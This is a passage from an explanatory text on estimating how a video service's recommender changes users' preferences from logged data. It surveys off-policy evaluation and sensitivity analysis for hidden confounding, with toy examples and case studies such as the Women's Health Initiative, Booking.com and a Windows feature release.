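The 10,000 users in the last example either saw a recommender or did not. Real users open an app hundreds of times, and what they see one day can change what they look for the next. An assessor of the video service therefore has to compare whole sequences of exposures, usually with logs from a different recommender than the one being asked about.

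Researchers in reinforcement learning call this task *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the results of one policy from records of a different one. A standard method reweights the logged users. Suppose the old policy showed a topic on half of all days, and the new one would show it on 60 percent. The assessor multiplies a user's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each day with the topic and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each day without it. After ten days, a user who saw the topic every day counts as 6.2 people, and one who never saw it counts as 0.1. In general,

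$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{\text{new}}] = \mathbb{E}\left[Y \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_t \mid H_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_t \mid H_t)}\right]$$

where $Y$ is the user's final preference, $A_t$ is the exposure on day $t$, and $H_t$ is the recorded history up to that day.

The formula is correct only under *sequential ignorability*, which requires that on every day, among users with the same recorded history, exposure is unrelated to how each user would respond. This is unconfoundedness repeated each day, so a longer log gives the assumption more chances to fail.

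### A small bias repeated every day

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give a toy example that carries over easily to the video service. Half of the users are going to develop a preference for a topic whatever they see, and the other half are not. Exposure has no effect on anyone. But the first group comes across the topic slightly more often. On any day, its members see the topic with probability $\sqrt{\Gamma}/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$, and the other users see it with probability $1/(1+\sqrt{\Gamma})$. With Γ = 1.5, these chances are 55 and 45 percent. (Γ here is on Rosenbaum's scale.)

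Each day of exposure multiplies the odds that a user belongs to the first group by $\sqrt{\Gamma}$. After $T$ days in a row, the odds are $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1. An assessor who cannot see the groups would therefore estimate that, if everyone saw the topic every day, the share who prefer it would be

$$\frac{\Gamma^{T/2}}{1+\Gamma^{T/2}}$$

The estimate for users who never see the topic is 1 minus this share. The true figure is 50 percent in both cases. For Γ = 1.5, the formula gives:

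| Days | Estimate if always exposed (%) | Estimate if never exposed (%) | Spurious effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 73 | 27 | 47 |
| 10 | 88 | 12 | 77 |
| 20 | 98 | 2 | 97 |

These are the results with unlimited data.

The same arithmetic makes breakdown values fall sharply as the days add up. To produce a spurious effect of 15 points after one day, this hidden factor needs a Γ of 1.83. After ten days it needs only 1.06, which means seeing the topic on 50.8 percent of days instead of 49.2. After 180 days, a Γ of 1.003 is enough, and nobody could rule out a hidden factor that weak as implausible.

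The bias is smaller but still grows over time when the comparison is more realistic than showing a topic every day versus never. If one policy shows the topic on a random 60 percent of days and the other on 40 percent, the spurious effect is 2 points after one day and 18 after ten.

An obvious remedy is to apply the single-exposure limits every day and multiply them. With Tan's Γ at 1.5 and even odds of exposure, each day's correction to a user's weight lies between 0.83 and 1.25. After ten days, the combined correction could range from 0.16 to 9.3. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this approach may be too conservative to be useful. Researchers have had to restrict the hidden cause in some other way to get informative bounds.

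### When the hidden cause affects only one decision

Namkoong and colleagues assume that the hidden factor influences exposure at a single known step. Their motivating case is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on unrecorded conditions, but afterwards staff follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

Even then, the bound depends heavily on the method. In the earlier example, 40 percent of the 5,000 exposed users moved towards the topic. With Rosenbaum's Γ set to 1.5, a naive calculation divides the 40 percent by Γ and gives 26.7 percent as the lowest share of all users who would move if everyone saw the recommender. But the exposed users' responses are known, so only the unexposed half of the population is in doubt. The share among them could be as low as 30.8 percent, which gives 35.4 percent overall.

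Namkoong and colleagues extend the tighter calculation to sequences of interactions. They reweight each outcome for the later steps, which have no hidden confounding, and then fit a regression that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. The heavier penalty lowers the fitted values so that they serve as a lower bound for users with each history.

In a simulation of sepsis patients over at most five steps, a hidden factor with Γ = 5 affected the first decision. The claim that immediate antibiotics were better than none held up to Γ = 5.6 under the new bounds, but only up to 1.75 under the naive bound. The claim was true, but an analyst using the naive bound would have abandoned it. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, the hidden factor affected only the second of two decisions. Ordinary off-policy evaluation favoured the worse treatment when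 Γ was 2, and the new bounds showed that its apparent advantage could be due to confounding.

This model could suit a service that asks new users to choose some topics and then builds every slate from logged inputs. It doesn't suit cases like election anxiety, which might affect what people search for every day. Namkoong and colleagues note that even two to five confounded decisions would make the optimisation nonconvex, so standard methods might not find the true minimum.

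### When the hidden cause changes at every step

Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step and still obtain useful bounds on a policy's long-run average result. Their method uses the ratio $w(s)$ of how often users would be in recorded state $s$ under the new policy to how often they were under the old one. In the long run, as many users must enter a state as leave it, which gives an equation linking these ratios to the true exposure probabilities. Those probabilities are unknown but lie within limits set by Tan's Γ. The bounds are the lowest and highest average results that any ratios give while satisfying the equation for some probabilities within those limits.

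Checking whether a particular set of ratios qualifies is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Finding the set with the lowest average is much harder, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search. In their small simulation, where the true average was 1.5, the bounds contained that value once Γ reached 3, the strength of the simulated confounding.

Kallus and Zhou's method gave informative bounds over an unlimited number of confounded steps, while Namkoong and colleagues' method did so for only one. Bruns-Smith traced the difference to an assumption about how the hidden factor behaves over time. Kallus and Zhou's bounds require $w(s)$ to be the same whatever the factor's value, which holds if the factor is redrawn at random at every step. Namkoong and colleagues allow the factor to persist from one step to the next.

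In the toy example, suppose that a fresh coin flip each day decides whether a user is inclined towards the topic, and that the outcome is the share of days on which they were inclined towards it. Exposure is again 55 percent likely on inclined days and 45 percent likely on the others. The spurious gap between users who were always exposed and those who never were is 10 points after one day and still 10 points after ten days. Exposure on one day is unrelated to inclination on any other day, so the daily biases don't add up to stronger evidence about who the user is.

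With a redrawn factor, the recorded states follow a *Markov decision process*: the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and exposure. The logs give biased estimates of those chances, but an analyst can bound the bias one step at a time. For a given state and exposure, Bruns-Smith solves a linear program that can be written as

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{x'} \hat P(x')\, w(x')\, v(x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \pi + \frac{1-\pi}{\Gamma} \le w(x') \le \pi + \Gamma(1-\pi), \quad \sum_{x'} \hat P(x')\, w(x') = 1$$

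Here $\hat P(x')$ is the logged share of users who moved to state $x'$, and $\pi$ is the logged chance of the exposure. The term $v(x')$ is the value of reaching that state, including the worst-case value of all later steps. The weights have the same limits as for a single exposure. The analyst solves the program for the last step, uses the answer as $v$ for the step before, and works back to the start.

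In an invented example involving preferences, nobody is keen on a topic at first, and half of all users see it each week. Among users who aren't keen, 20 percent of those who see the topic become keen by the next week, compared with 10 percent of those who don't. Among users who are keen, 90 percent of those who see it stay keen, compared with 80 percent of those who don't. The effect is the share of users who would be keen if everyone saw the topic every week, minus the share who would be keen if nobody ever saw it.

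| Weeks | Effect at Γ = 1 (points) | Range at Γ = 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 17 |
| 5 | 28 | 12 to 43 |
| 10 | 32 | 14 to 49 |

The range widens at first and then almost stops widening, because only about 70 percent of any difference between users carries over to the next week. If the hidden factor is redrawn each week, the assessor can conclude after ten weeks that exposure increased interest in the topic.

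### Limiting how much the hidden cause changes preferences

Γ limits only the hidden factor's link with exposure. Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ, which limits how far the factor can move the odds of each next state from the logged odds. In the example, 20 percent of exposed users become keen in a given week, which is odds of 1 to 4. With Δ = 2, the factor can at most halve those odds to 1 to 8 or double them to 1 to 2, so the chance of becoming keen lies between 11 and 33 percent. If Δ = 1, the factor has no influence on preferences, so its link with exposure no longer matters.

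In Bruns-Smith's experiments, this extra information often determined whether a new policy could be shown to be better than the old one. He used four small simulated problems in which the new policy outperformed the old one when there was no confounding. With a limit on Γ alone, the lower bound for the new policy fell to the old policy's value at Γ = 6 in one problem and at Γ below 3 in the other three. With Δ = 2 as well, the lower bound stayed above the old policy's value in three of the four problems for every Γ tested, up to 10.

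An assessor would need a reason for choosing a particular Δ and can't get one from clicks alone. Bruns-Smith expects experts who understand how the system works to provide it. Doctors may know roughly how much an unrecorded illness slows recovery, but much less is known about how anxiety affects how quickly people acquire a taste for sensational news.

Bruns-Smith also compared his bounds with those of Namkoong and colleagues on the same problems. Only the first step was confounded, because Namkoong and colleagues' method allows no more than that. In the simplest problem, which had five steps, the new policy's estimated value was 0.519 when confounding was ignored. His lower bound was 0.254, and theirs was 0.044. In a 20-step problem, the estimate was −15.7, his lower bound was −16.0, and theirs was −64.5.

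He attributes the gap to persistence, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because his method also uses Δ, which has no counterpart in Namkoong and colleagues' method. The methods also differ in using Tan's definition of Γ (his) and Rosenbaum's (theirs), so he gave each the true value on its own scale. When he gave both the same Γ, which favours Namkoong and colleagues, their bounds improved in two problems but remained unusable in the other two.

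### When the hidden cause persists

The ten-week result above depends on weekly redrawing. Without confounding, 65 percent of always-exposed users and 32 percent of never-exposed users would end up keen. Suppose instead that a lasting trait decides who ends up keen and the assessor compares only final preferences. A Rosenbaum Γ of 1.14 would then be enough for the trait to produce the whole difference.

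A persistent trait can mislead an assessor even if it has no influence on exposure. Suppose the service flips a coin each week to decide whether a user sees the topic. Half of the users are susceptible, and each exposure has a 50 percent chance of making them permanently keen on it. The others never become keen. If everyone saw the topic every week for ten weeks, almost exactly half of all users would end up keen.

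An analyst who doesn't know about susceptibility might estimate, for each week, how often exposed users who weren't yet keen became keen, and then chain the ten estimates together to predict the result of constant exposure. With unlimited data, this predicts that 74 percent of users would end up keen. That figure is too high because people who have seen the topic many times without becoming keen are mostly not susceptible. The logged users saw it only half the time, so more of those who weren't yet keen were still susceptible, and they became keen at a higher rate than people with constant exposure would.

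Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* that this failure can be severe. They study fitted Q-evaluation, a common method that works backwards from the last step and predicts future rewards from the current state. In their example, Γ is 1 and a hidden factor depends on its earlier values. The true total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, but even with unlimited data the estimate grows only with the logarithm of that number.

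The results are less discouraging for redrawn factors. With Γ = 1 + ε and $H$ steps, no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\varepsilon H$, since two different worlds can produce identical logs. But fitted Q-evaluation and two methods for computing lower bounds keep the error within the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, so the error shrinks to zero as the confounding does. This isn't true when the factor has memory.

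In the coin-flip example, the assessor could avoid the error by looking only at users who happened to see the topic in all ten weeks. Half of them would be keen, which is the right answer, but only about one user in a thousand would qualify. The weighting formula at the start of this section works the same way, so it remains valid when exposure is random but needs very large logs for long sequences. Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps.

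Carroll and colleagues' network is also partly protected here, because it uses a user's whole history instead of only the latest state. It could learn that a user who doesn't change after repeated exposure is probably less susceptible. But it couldn't learn this reliably for a new policy that produces longer runs of exposure than the logs contain.

### Which case fits people's preferences?

The confounders that could most distort a verdict about preferences tend to last. An interest in politics can last for decades, the effects of a divorce or a lost job for years, and anxiety about an election for months. Each could affect both what someone watches and how their tastes develop. Some other influences change daily, such as a train delay that gives someone an extra half hour to watch videos, or a link from a friend.

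The methods that assume redrawn factors also assume that the analyst observes the preference state whose path they are bounding. In the ten-week example, that meant knowing which users were keen. A real service has to infer this from clicks, and whatever the inference misses is an unrecorded trait that persists and affects both what users search for and what they will want next month. The hidden cause that the analyst needs to rule out may therefore be part of the preference they are trying to measure.

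Kallus and Zhou's assumption does not generally cover traits that are fixed for each person, such as socio-economic status, although they write that it does. Suppose anxious users are keen on a topic 80 percent of the time under both the old and the new policy, while calm users are keen 20 percent of the time under the old policy and 40 percent under the new one. The ratio $w$ for the keen state is then 1 for anxious users and 2 for calm users, but the method needs it to be the same for both. In a later paper, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) treat such traits as outside the method unless the recorded data captures them.

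A trait can last for years and still cause no trouble if the records reveal it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a patient's frailty, which regular tests of physical function may capture, and contrast it with socio-economic status, which medical records seldom capture. On the video service, a year of viewing history may reveal a long-standing interest in politics, but it is less likely to reveal that someone lost their job in March.

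Bruns-Smith and Zhou also make the assumption partly testable. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, hidden factors have no memory of their own exactly when the recorded data is Markov, meaning that once the current state is known, older history doesn't help predict the next state or exposure. An analyst can therefore check whether adding older records improves predictions. In the coin-flip example it would, because users who had often seen the topic without becoming keen would be less likely to become keen next time.

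If older records help, the analyst can add them to the state. In a study of real intensive-care patients with sepsis, Bruns-Smith and Zhou found that records from one and two steps earlier improved predictions. Records from three and four steps earlier showed no clear benefit, and the third could have reduced the prediction error by at most 2.4 percent, so they used only the first two. They acknowledge that a persistent factor could remain, since a test may miss a weak dependence. As records are added, fewer users share the same history, and in the worst case the effective sample shrinks exponentially with the number of records added.

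A simulation suggests how much this helps when the hidden factor only partly persists. Bruns-Smith and Zhou gave simulated patients a hidden condition that stayed the same from one step to the next 85 percent of the time, and used the confounded records to choose treatments. Ignoring the confounding scored −2.34, while always giving the moderate treatment would have scored 0. Allowing for confounding (with Γ set to 3) raised the score to −1.86, and adding one earlier record raised it to −1.64. Together, the two changes recovered about 30 percent of the loss.

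Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their own method when the assessor's main worry is a lasting trait and the data fails the Markov test. They recommend measuring more about each person or using models with an explicit hidden state. That advice applies to most assessments of preference change, so the pessimistic results apply by default. A report that gives narrow bounds over many weeks should explain why no important hidden cause persists.

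Even hidden factors that are redrawn at each step can greatly widen the bounds if preferences reinforce themselves. Bruns-Smith and Zhou analyse a simple model in which a fraction θ of the current state carries over to the next step. The allowance for hidden confounding in the total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps if θ is below 1, with the square of that number if θ equals 1, and exponentially if θ is above 1. A taste that fades without new exposure resembles the case where θ is below 1. A taste that leads people to seek out ever more of the same content could resemble the case where θ is above 1, at least for a while. Critics of recommenders worry most about this kind of spiral.

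### Adding structure to narrow the bounds

If a hidden trait never changes, a long record may reveal it. Kausik and colleagues sort users into groups whose states change in similar ways, estimate the new policy's result within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. They tested this on simulated sepsis patients after hiding which ones had diabetes. With records of 60 steps, the method clearly outperformed one that ignored the hidden condition.

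They guarantee a single correct value rather than a range, but only under strong conditions. The groups must differ noticeably in how they respond in states that both visit often, and each record must be long enough for the user's behaviour to settle into a stable pattern. A lasting shift in preferences fits these conditions poorly, because a user who has changed for good may never return to the states that would distinguish the groups. A trait that appears halfway through the record, such as anxiety that begins with the campaign, isn't fixed.

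Proxies and instruments can also add structure, as they do for a single exposure. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the resulting intervals are wider than those for unconfounded data but still have guaranteed coverage in finite samples. The assessor still has to justify the proxy or instrument at every step, because a newsletter subscription that indicates political interest in January may be a result of the recommendations by June.

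Other bounds don't rely on a Markov model. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends Tan's single-exposure model to several periods and derives sharp bounds as well as simpler, more conservative ones. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) applies Tan's model to policies that make an exposure somewhat more or less likely instead of forcing it on everyone. This suits recommenders, since an update typically changes how often a topic appears. But the paper works through only two time points in detail and describes technical obstacles to practical estimators, so it can't be applied directly to six months of daily use.

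Recent work in reinforcement learning often treats hidden confounding one step at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a method that caps the hidden confounder's influence at each decision and subtracts its worst-case effect. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) models the confounder as noise that arrives separately at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes finding workable methods for learning policies over an unlimited horizon as a significant challenge when the data isn't Markov.

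In the meantime, an assessor can find out in which period a hidden factor could most easily overturn the result. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to repeated exposures with a single final outcome, and reports robustness separately for each period. For the video service, this might show that a weak hidden factor in the last weeks before the election would be enough, while one in January would have to be much stronger. The service would then know when a survey of its users' moods and interests would be most useful.

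## How strong could hidden confounding be, and what do experiments settle?

In the example of the 10,000 users, a hidden factor with a Γ of 1.6 on Tan's scale could explain the whole 15-point difference. The assessor still has to judge whether election anxiety, or anything else the service did not record, could be that strong.

### Recorded traits as a yardstick

The usual approach is to treat a recorded trait as if it were unrecorded. Suppose that the service has adjusted for whether users follow politicians' accounts, and that the breakdown value is still 1.6. Half of the users follow such accounts, and 60 percent of them saw the recommender, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The odds of exposure are therefore 1 for users overall, 1.5 for followers and 0.67 for the rest, so leaving the trait out would create hidden confounding with a Γ of 1.5. This is below 1.6, so if anxiety affects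 exposure no more strongly than this trait does, the recommender still had a positive effect.

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out that the answer depends on which traits the analyst leaves out. Suppose the service also records who watches political debates, and the same people do both. Dropping either trait alone changes almost nothing, because the other still identifies these users, so each trait would seem to have a Γ near 1. Dropping both gives a Γ of 1.5. An analyst could also pick weak traits on purpose to make a breakdown value look large. McClean and colleagues offer no general rule against this, because the right choice depends on knowledge of the subject.

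The yardstick is itself an estimate, with its own sampling error. McClean and colleagues therefore build it into the model, capping hidden confounding $U$ at a multiple of measured confounding $M$:

$$U \le \Gamma M$$

Here Γ is the ratio of hidden to measured confounding, so Γ = 2 allows hidden factors to be twice as strong as the measured ones. Accounting for the uncertainty in $M$ can make a result look more or less robust than the usual comparison does.

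Comparison with recorded traits can fail even when the analyst's beliefs about the hidden factor are correct. Cinelli and Hazlett, in *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, show this with an artificial example:

$$D = X + Z + U_D, \qquad Y = X + Z + U_Y$$

For the video service, $D$ could be the amount of exposure, $Y$ the later preference, $X$ a recorded interest in politics and $Z$ unrecorded anxiety. The terms on the right of the equations are independent and have equal variance. Exposure has no effect on preference, but a regression that adjusts only for $X$ estimates an effect of 0.5. The analyst correctly believes that anxiety is exactly as strong as interest in politics and unrelated to it, and so assumes that anxiety explains the same shares of variation as interest does. Calculated from the equations, these shares are 33 percent for exposure and 10 percent for preference. With them,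 the formula behind the robustness value lowers the estimate only to about 0.31. The analyst concludes that a factor like $X$ could not explain the result, although anxiety, which is such a factor, explains all of it.

The borrowed shares are too small for two reasons. Interest explains a third of the total variation in exposure, but anxiety explains half of the variation that interest leaves unexplained, and the formula uses the second figure. Also, among users with the same exposure, those with a strong interest in politics tend to be less anxious, because either trait could have raised their exposure to that level. This makes interest's influence on preferences look weaker than it is. Anxiety accounts for 33 percent of the remaining variation in preferences, rather than the borrowed 10 percent. With the right figures, the formula gives a bias of exactly 0.5. Cinelli and Hazlett supply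 a bound that makes these corrections.

In that example the hidden factor is unrelated to the recorded one, which is rarely plausible. Anxious users, for instance, probably follow more politicians. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, warn that popular methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when hidden and recorded factors are correlated. They propose a measure that allows for any such correlation, and use it to reanalyse a study of how life on the American frontier shaped modern beliefs. The original study had concluded that hidden factors did not affect its findings. With the new measure, the effects on questionnaire answers were often fragile, while those on elections and property taxes were robust.

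Even a well-made comparison gives only a sense of scale. According to *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), benchmarks do not limit how strong the real confounder could be unless the analyst assumes that it is broadly interchangeable with the recorded traits. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) likewise cautions that benchmarks cannot rule out confounding. For a recommender, the assumption of interchangeability is doubtful, because engineers choose which traits to record because they help predict clicks, and the traits that make someone's tastes change may be quite different.

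### Confounding that the usual data checks miss

Merkov and colleagues showed that dropping features can turn a recommender's own inputs into confounders. They describe a similar problem when different teams at a company build different parts of a system. One team predicts whether a user will click on an item, and another predicts whether a click will lead to a sale. The system picks the item with the highest product of the two probabilities. If the teams use different features, both sets influence what users see, but each team's model includes only its own set, so the features it lacks confound its estimates. The sales team has a good reason to use fewer features, because it can train only on the small share of cases in which someone clicked.

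The remedy is to fit one model with all the features and derive simpler rules from it. Merkov and colleagues argue this from the structure of such systems and do not measure how much confounding it causes in a real one. An assessor can still ask for the inputs of every model that helped choose the slates, not just those of the final model.

Standard checks on logged data would not reveal the omission. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, simulate a recommender that chooses between two items. Each user has a 70 percent chance of liking the general item. Everyone in one group likes the niche item, and nobody else does. If this group makes up 40 percent of users and the recommender gives each user the suitable item 90 percent of the time, it shows the niche item on 42 percent of occasions, and 86 percent of the people who see it like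 it. An analyst whose log omits group membership would conclude that everyone should get the niche item, even though only 40 percent of all users would like it.

A common check in off-policy evaluation is whether the weights average 1. To evaluate a policy that always shows the niche item, the analyst gives a weight of 1/0.42 to the 42 percent of records with that item and zero to the rest, so the average is 1. Jeunen and London prove that the check always passes when analysts estimate the weights from the same confounded log, however strong the confounding.

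### Effects where there should be none

Analysts can look for confounding with a *negative control outcome*, something that the exposure could not have affected but that the hidden factor probably did. In another invented example, the service examines the three months before its recommender launched and finds that 14 percent of the users who would later see the recommender moved towards the topic, compared with 10 percent of the others. The recommender cannot have caused a difference that came before it. The odds that a user who moved early was later exposed were 14 to 10, so a factor with a Γ of at least 1.4 must have affected exposure.

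The service can adjust for these early moves, but whatever caused them may have continued after the launch. If it continued at the same strength, the recommender's effect would still be positive, since that claim fails only at 1.6. The claim that the effect exceeds 5 points would fail, because its breakdown value is 1.37. If the two groups had moved equally before the launch, the assessor would have learned less, because anxiety that began with the campaign could not show up in data from before it.

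By contrast, when a service has millions of users, a test of whether confounding is exactly zero will almost always detect some, so it is more useful to estimate how strong the confounding is.

### A small random slice of traffic

A service can obtain such an estimate by showing a few users a randomly chosen policy. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) use a randomised trial to find a lower bound on Γ. For each value of Γ, they compute the range of effects that the nonrandom data allow. The lower bound is the smallest Γ whose range is compatible with the trial.

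Suppose the recommender's estimated effect is 3 points in a random slice of the video service's traffic but 15 points in the logs. The lowest effect compatible with the logs falls to 3 points at Γ = 1.46, so the confounding must be at least that strong if the experimental estimate is exact. But with 1,000 users in each arm of the slice, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true effect could be as high as 7. The data then rule out only values of Γ below about 1.29, even ignoring sampling error in the logs.

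Estimating Γ can be useful even if the slice already measures the effect, because the slice may cover only one topic for one month. The estimate can inform the analysis of other topics and months for which only logs exist, but only if confounding is similar there, which cannot be checked using the slice.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied their method to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy with both a trial and an observational study. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease and stroke, while the trial indicated the opposite. Researchers later identified a major hidden factor, the time since each woman had started the therapy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared their lower bound with the breakdown value, first for all patients and then for those who had not used the therapy before.

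| Outcome | Patients | Breakdown value | Lower bound on Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | New users | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | New users | 1.017 | 1.052 |

Where the lower bound on confounding is higher than a finding's breakdown value, the confounding is strong enough to undermine the finding. That happened in every case except heart disease among new users. For stroke, experts had already suspected that further hidden factors remained. Even a Γ of 1.2 can matter, since findings that had misled doctors for years had breakdown values below that level.

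The method can miss strong confounding when a factor greatly affects exposure but hardly affects the outcome, or when the confounding cancels out on average. It can also report confounding that isn't there. If the service ran its slice in a quiet month and took its logs from the election campaign, the recommender's effect may have differed between the two periods, and the method could report that difference as confounding.

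### Expert limits at Booking.com

When an experiment is impossible, experts have to decide which hidden factors are plausible. Data scientists and business experts at Booking.com wanted to know whether extra products such as taxis bring customers back. Before estimating anything, they drew diagrams of the possible causes and identified customer loyalty as the main factor that the records captured only in part. The company's dataset covered more than 20 million trips, but the results Bach and colleagues published come from a simulated version of it, in which the true effect is known.

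In the simulation, the estimate was 0.123 additional accommodation bookings per customer over six months, with a confidence interval from 0.107 to 0.139. The robustness value was 5.4 percent, or 4.8 percent after allowing for sampling error. The team used customers' membership status and level, which resemble loyalty, as a benchmark. A hidden factor as strong as these would explain 11 percent of the remaining variation in bookings and 0.3 percent of the average odds of buying the extra product. The effect could then be as low as 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error, so the team judged the positive effect robust.

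The true effect was 0.070. The analysis got the direction right, but the original estimate was 76 percent too high, and the true effect fell just below even the widened range. Bach and colleagues note that the range's lower limit was closer to the truth than the estimate that assumed no hidden confounding, which is a real benefit of the analysis. But an assessor who used the range to conclude that the effect exceeded 0.0705 would have been wrong.

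In the company's actual analysis, the team also tested a stronger hidden factor, equal to all the measures of loyalty combined, and the range then included negative effects. The experts judged a factor that strong implausible and concluded that the effect was fairly robust, so the conclusion depended on their judgment rather than on the data. An assessor should therefore record who set the limit on the hidden factor's strength and why, preferably before anyone knows which limit would change the verdict. This matters most when the experts work for the company whose product is being assessed.

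### A Windows feature that people chose and Microsoft assigned

Analysts can seldom compare an estimate based on voluntary use with the true effect. Young and Dillon (2026) could do so in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* because Microsoft released one Windows feature in two ways. In the first two weeks of December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6 percent of about 435,000 devices. In a separate sample of about 445,000 devices, 4.5 percent of users had already switched it on themselves.

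Both samples included data on hours of use, browser use, region, manufacturer, technical specifications and user type. People who adopted the feature used their devices about 42 percent more than those who did not. Young and Dillon used five standard methods to try to recover the experimental results from the voluntary sample. Microsoft has not disclosed what the feature does or what the two outcomes measure, except that one was a general measure of device performance and the other was the feature's intended target.

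For the general outcome, the method worked. Adopters scored 1.21 units higher than other users, while the feature's effect in the experiment was 0.210. Young and Dillon removed the 32 percent of devices that had too few comparable adopters or non-adopters, which reduced the raw difference to 0.55. Adjusting for the recorded traits then brought the estimate to 0.206. Success depended on careful modelling. Some poorly tuned models did no better than the raw difference, and one random forest with default settings produced an estimate of −55.

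All five methods failed for the targeted outcome. The best estimate was a 54 percent decline in its probability, but the true decline was 43 percent. Adjusting for the recorded traits barely changed the raw difference.

Young and Dillon then asked what a reader without the experiment would have concluded. They calculated robustness values assuming that a hidden factor's influences on adoption and on the outcome have a correlation of 0.5.

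| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the experiment | +0.21 units | 43% decline |
| Best estimate from voluntary use | +0.21 units | 54% decline |
| Robustness value against zero | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The correct estimate looked fragile, unlike the wrong one. A hidden factor could erase the effect on the general outcome by explaining only 1.31 percent of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome. Explaining 0.6 percent of both would be enough to bring the confidence interval to zero. Total device use, the strongest recorded trait, is powerful enough to make such a factor plausible. But its correlation is only about 0.1, and a hidden factor with a correlation that low would cause much less bias.

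The robustness values differ so much because the feature changed the general outcome by 0.03 standard deviations and the targeted one by 3.6. A larger effect takes a stronger hidden factor to erase. But the error in the targeted estimate was about a fifth of the estimate, and a hidden factor could produce that error with only a fifth of the combined strength needed to erase the estimate. If a regulator had prohibited declines of more than 50 percent, the voluntary data would have led to the wrong verdict, even though the estimate easily passed the test against zero.

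Comparison with recorded traits did not reveal the error either. None of the traits predicted the targeted outcome well, so Young and Dillon used a benchmark from the general outcome. A hidden factor as strong as total device use would have moved the estimate by about one percentage point, roughly a tenth of the actual error. The assumed correlation of 0.5 was also less cautious for the targeted outcome than for the general one. In their table, total device use has a correlation of −0.84 for the targeted outcome.

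Among adopters, the model that predicted the targeted outcome scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing, a sign of trouble that was visible without the experiment. Young and Dillon recommend checking how well the recorded traits predict the outcome. They also recommend testing estimates against both zero and values that matter for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment. For the video service, that value would be the 5-point threshold.

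They also compared devices without the feature across the two samples and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This shows the samples were similar, but it cannot show how adopters differed from other users in the same sample.

Young and Dillon attribute the error to one or more missing confounders, probably because Microsoft's standard list of traits omitted something specific to the targeted outcome. Differences in how long people had used the feature could also explain part of the error. The adopters had switched it on before the study began, in some cases perhaps months earlier, while the experimental group had it for only two weeks. If the effect grows with time, the estimates from the two samples reflect somewhat different things. An assessor would face the same ambiguity when comparing long-standing users of a recommender with people newly assigned to it.

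The ranking of effects was more reliable than their sizes, as it was for Carroll and colleagues' simulated users. When Young and Dillon divided devices into groups, the voluntary data put the effects in the same order as the experiment. But the voluntary data gave a decline of 56 percentage points instead of 46 for the most affected group, and 41 instead of 23 for the least affected.

### What random assignment leaves open

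Random assignment removes confounding from the comparison between the groups as assigned. Participants can still drop out, fail to follow their assignment or affect one another.

Suppose the video service assigns its recommender at random and later surveys users' preferences. Of the exposed users, 90 percent reply, and 42 percent of those who reply prefer sensational coverage. Of the unexposed users, 80 percent reply, and 35 percent of those who reply prefer it. The 7-point difference may arise partly because the recommender affected who replied. If we assume nothing about the preferences of users who did not reply, the effect on all users could be anywhere from −10.2 to +19.8 points.

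In 2009 the economist David Lee published a way to narrow such ranges. It assumes that exposure affects replies in only one direction. Here, everyone who would reply without the recommender would also reply with it. Out of every 100 exposed users, 80 would then have replied in either case, and 10 replied only because of the recommender. Nobody knows which 10. There are 37.8 exposed users per 100 who replied and prefer sensational coverage. If all of the 10 are among them, the share among the other 80 is 27.8/80, or 34.75 percent. If none are, it is 37.8/80, or 47.25 percent. Subtracting the 35 percent in the unexposed group gives

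$$-0.25 \le \text{effect} \le 12.25 \text{ points}$$

These *Lee bounds* apply only to users who would have replied either way. They also assume that the recommender affects whether people reply in only one direction, which could easily be false if it keeps some people on the app and drives others away.

Some users will not follow their assignment, but researchers can still use it as an instrument for the feed they actually use. If 40 percent of the people assigned to a chronological feed switch back to the ranked one, a difference of 3 points between the groups as assigned implies an effect of 5 points among those who complied, since 3/0.6 = 5. This estimate leaves out the people who switch back, who may be the most attached to the ranked feed.

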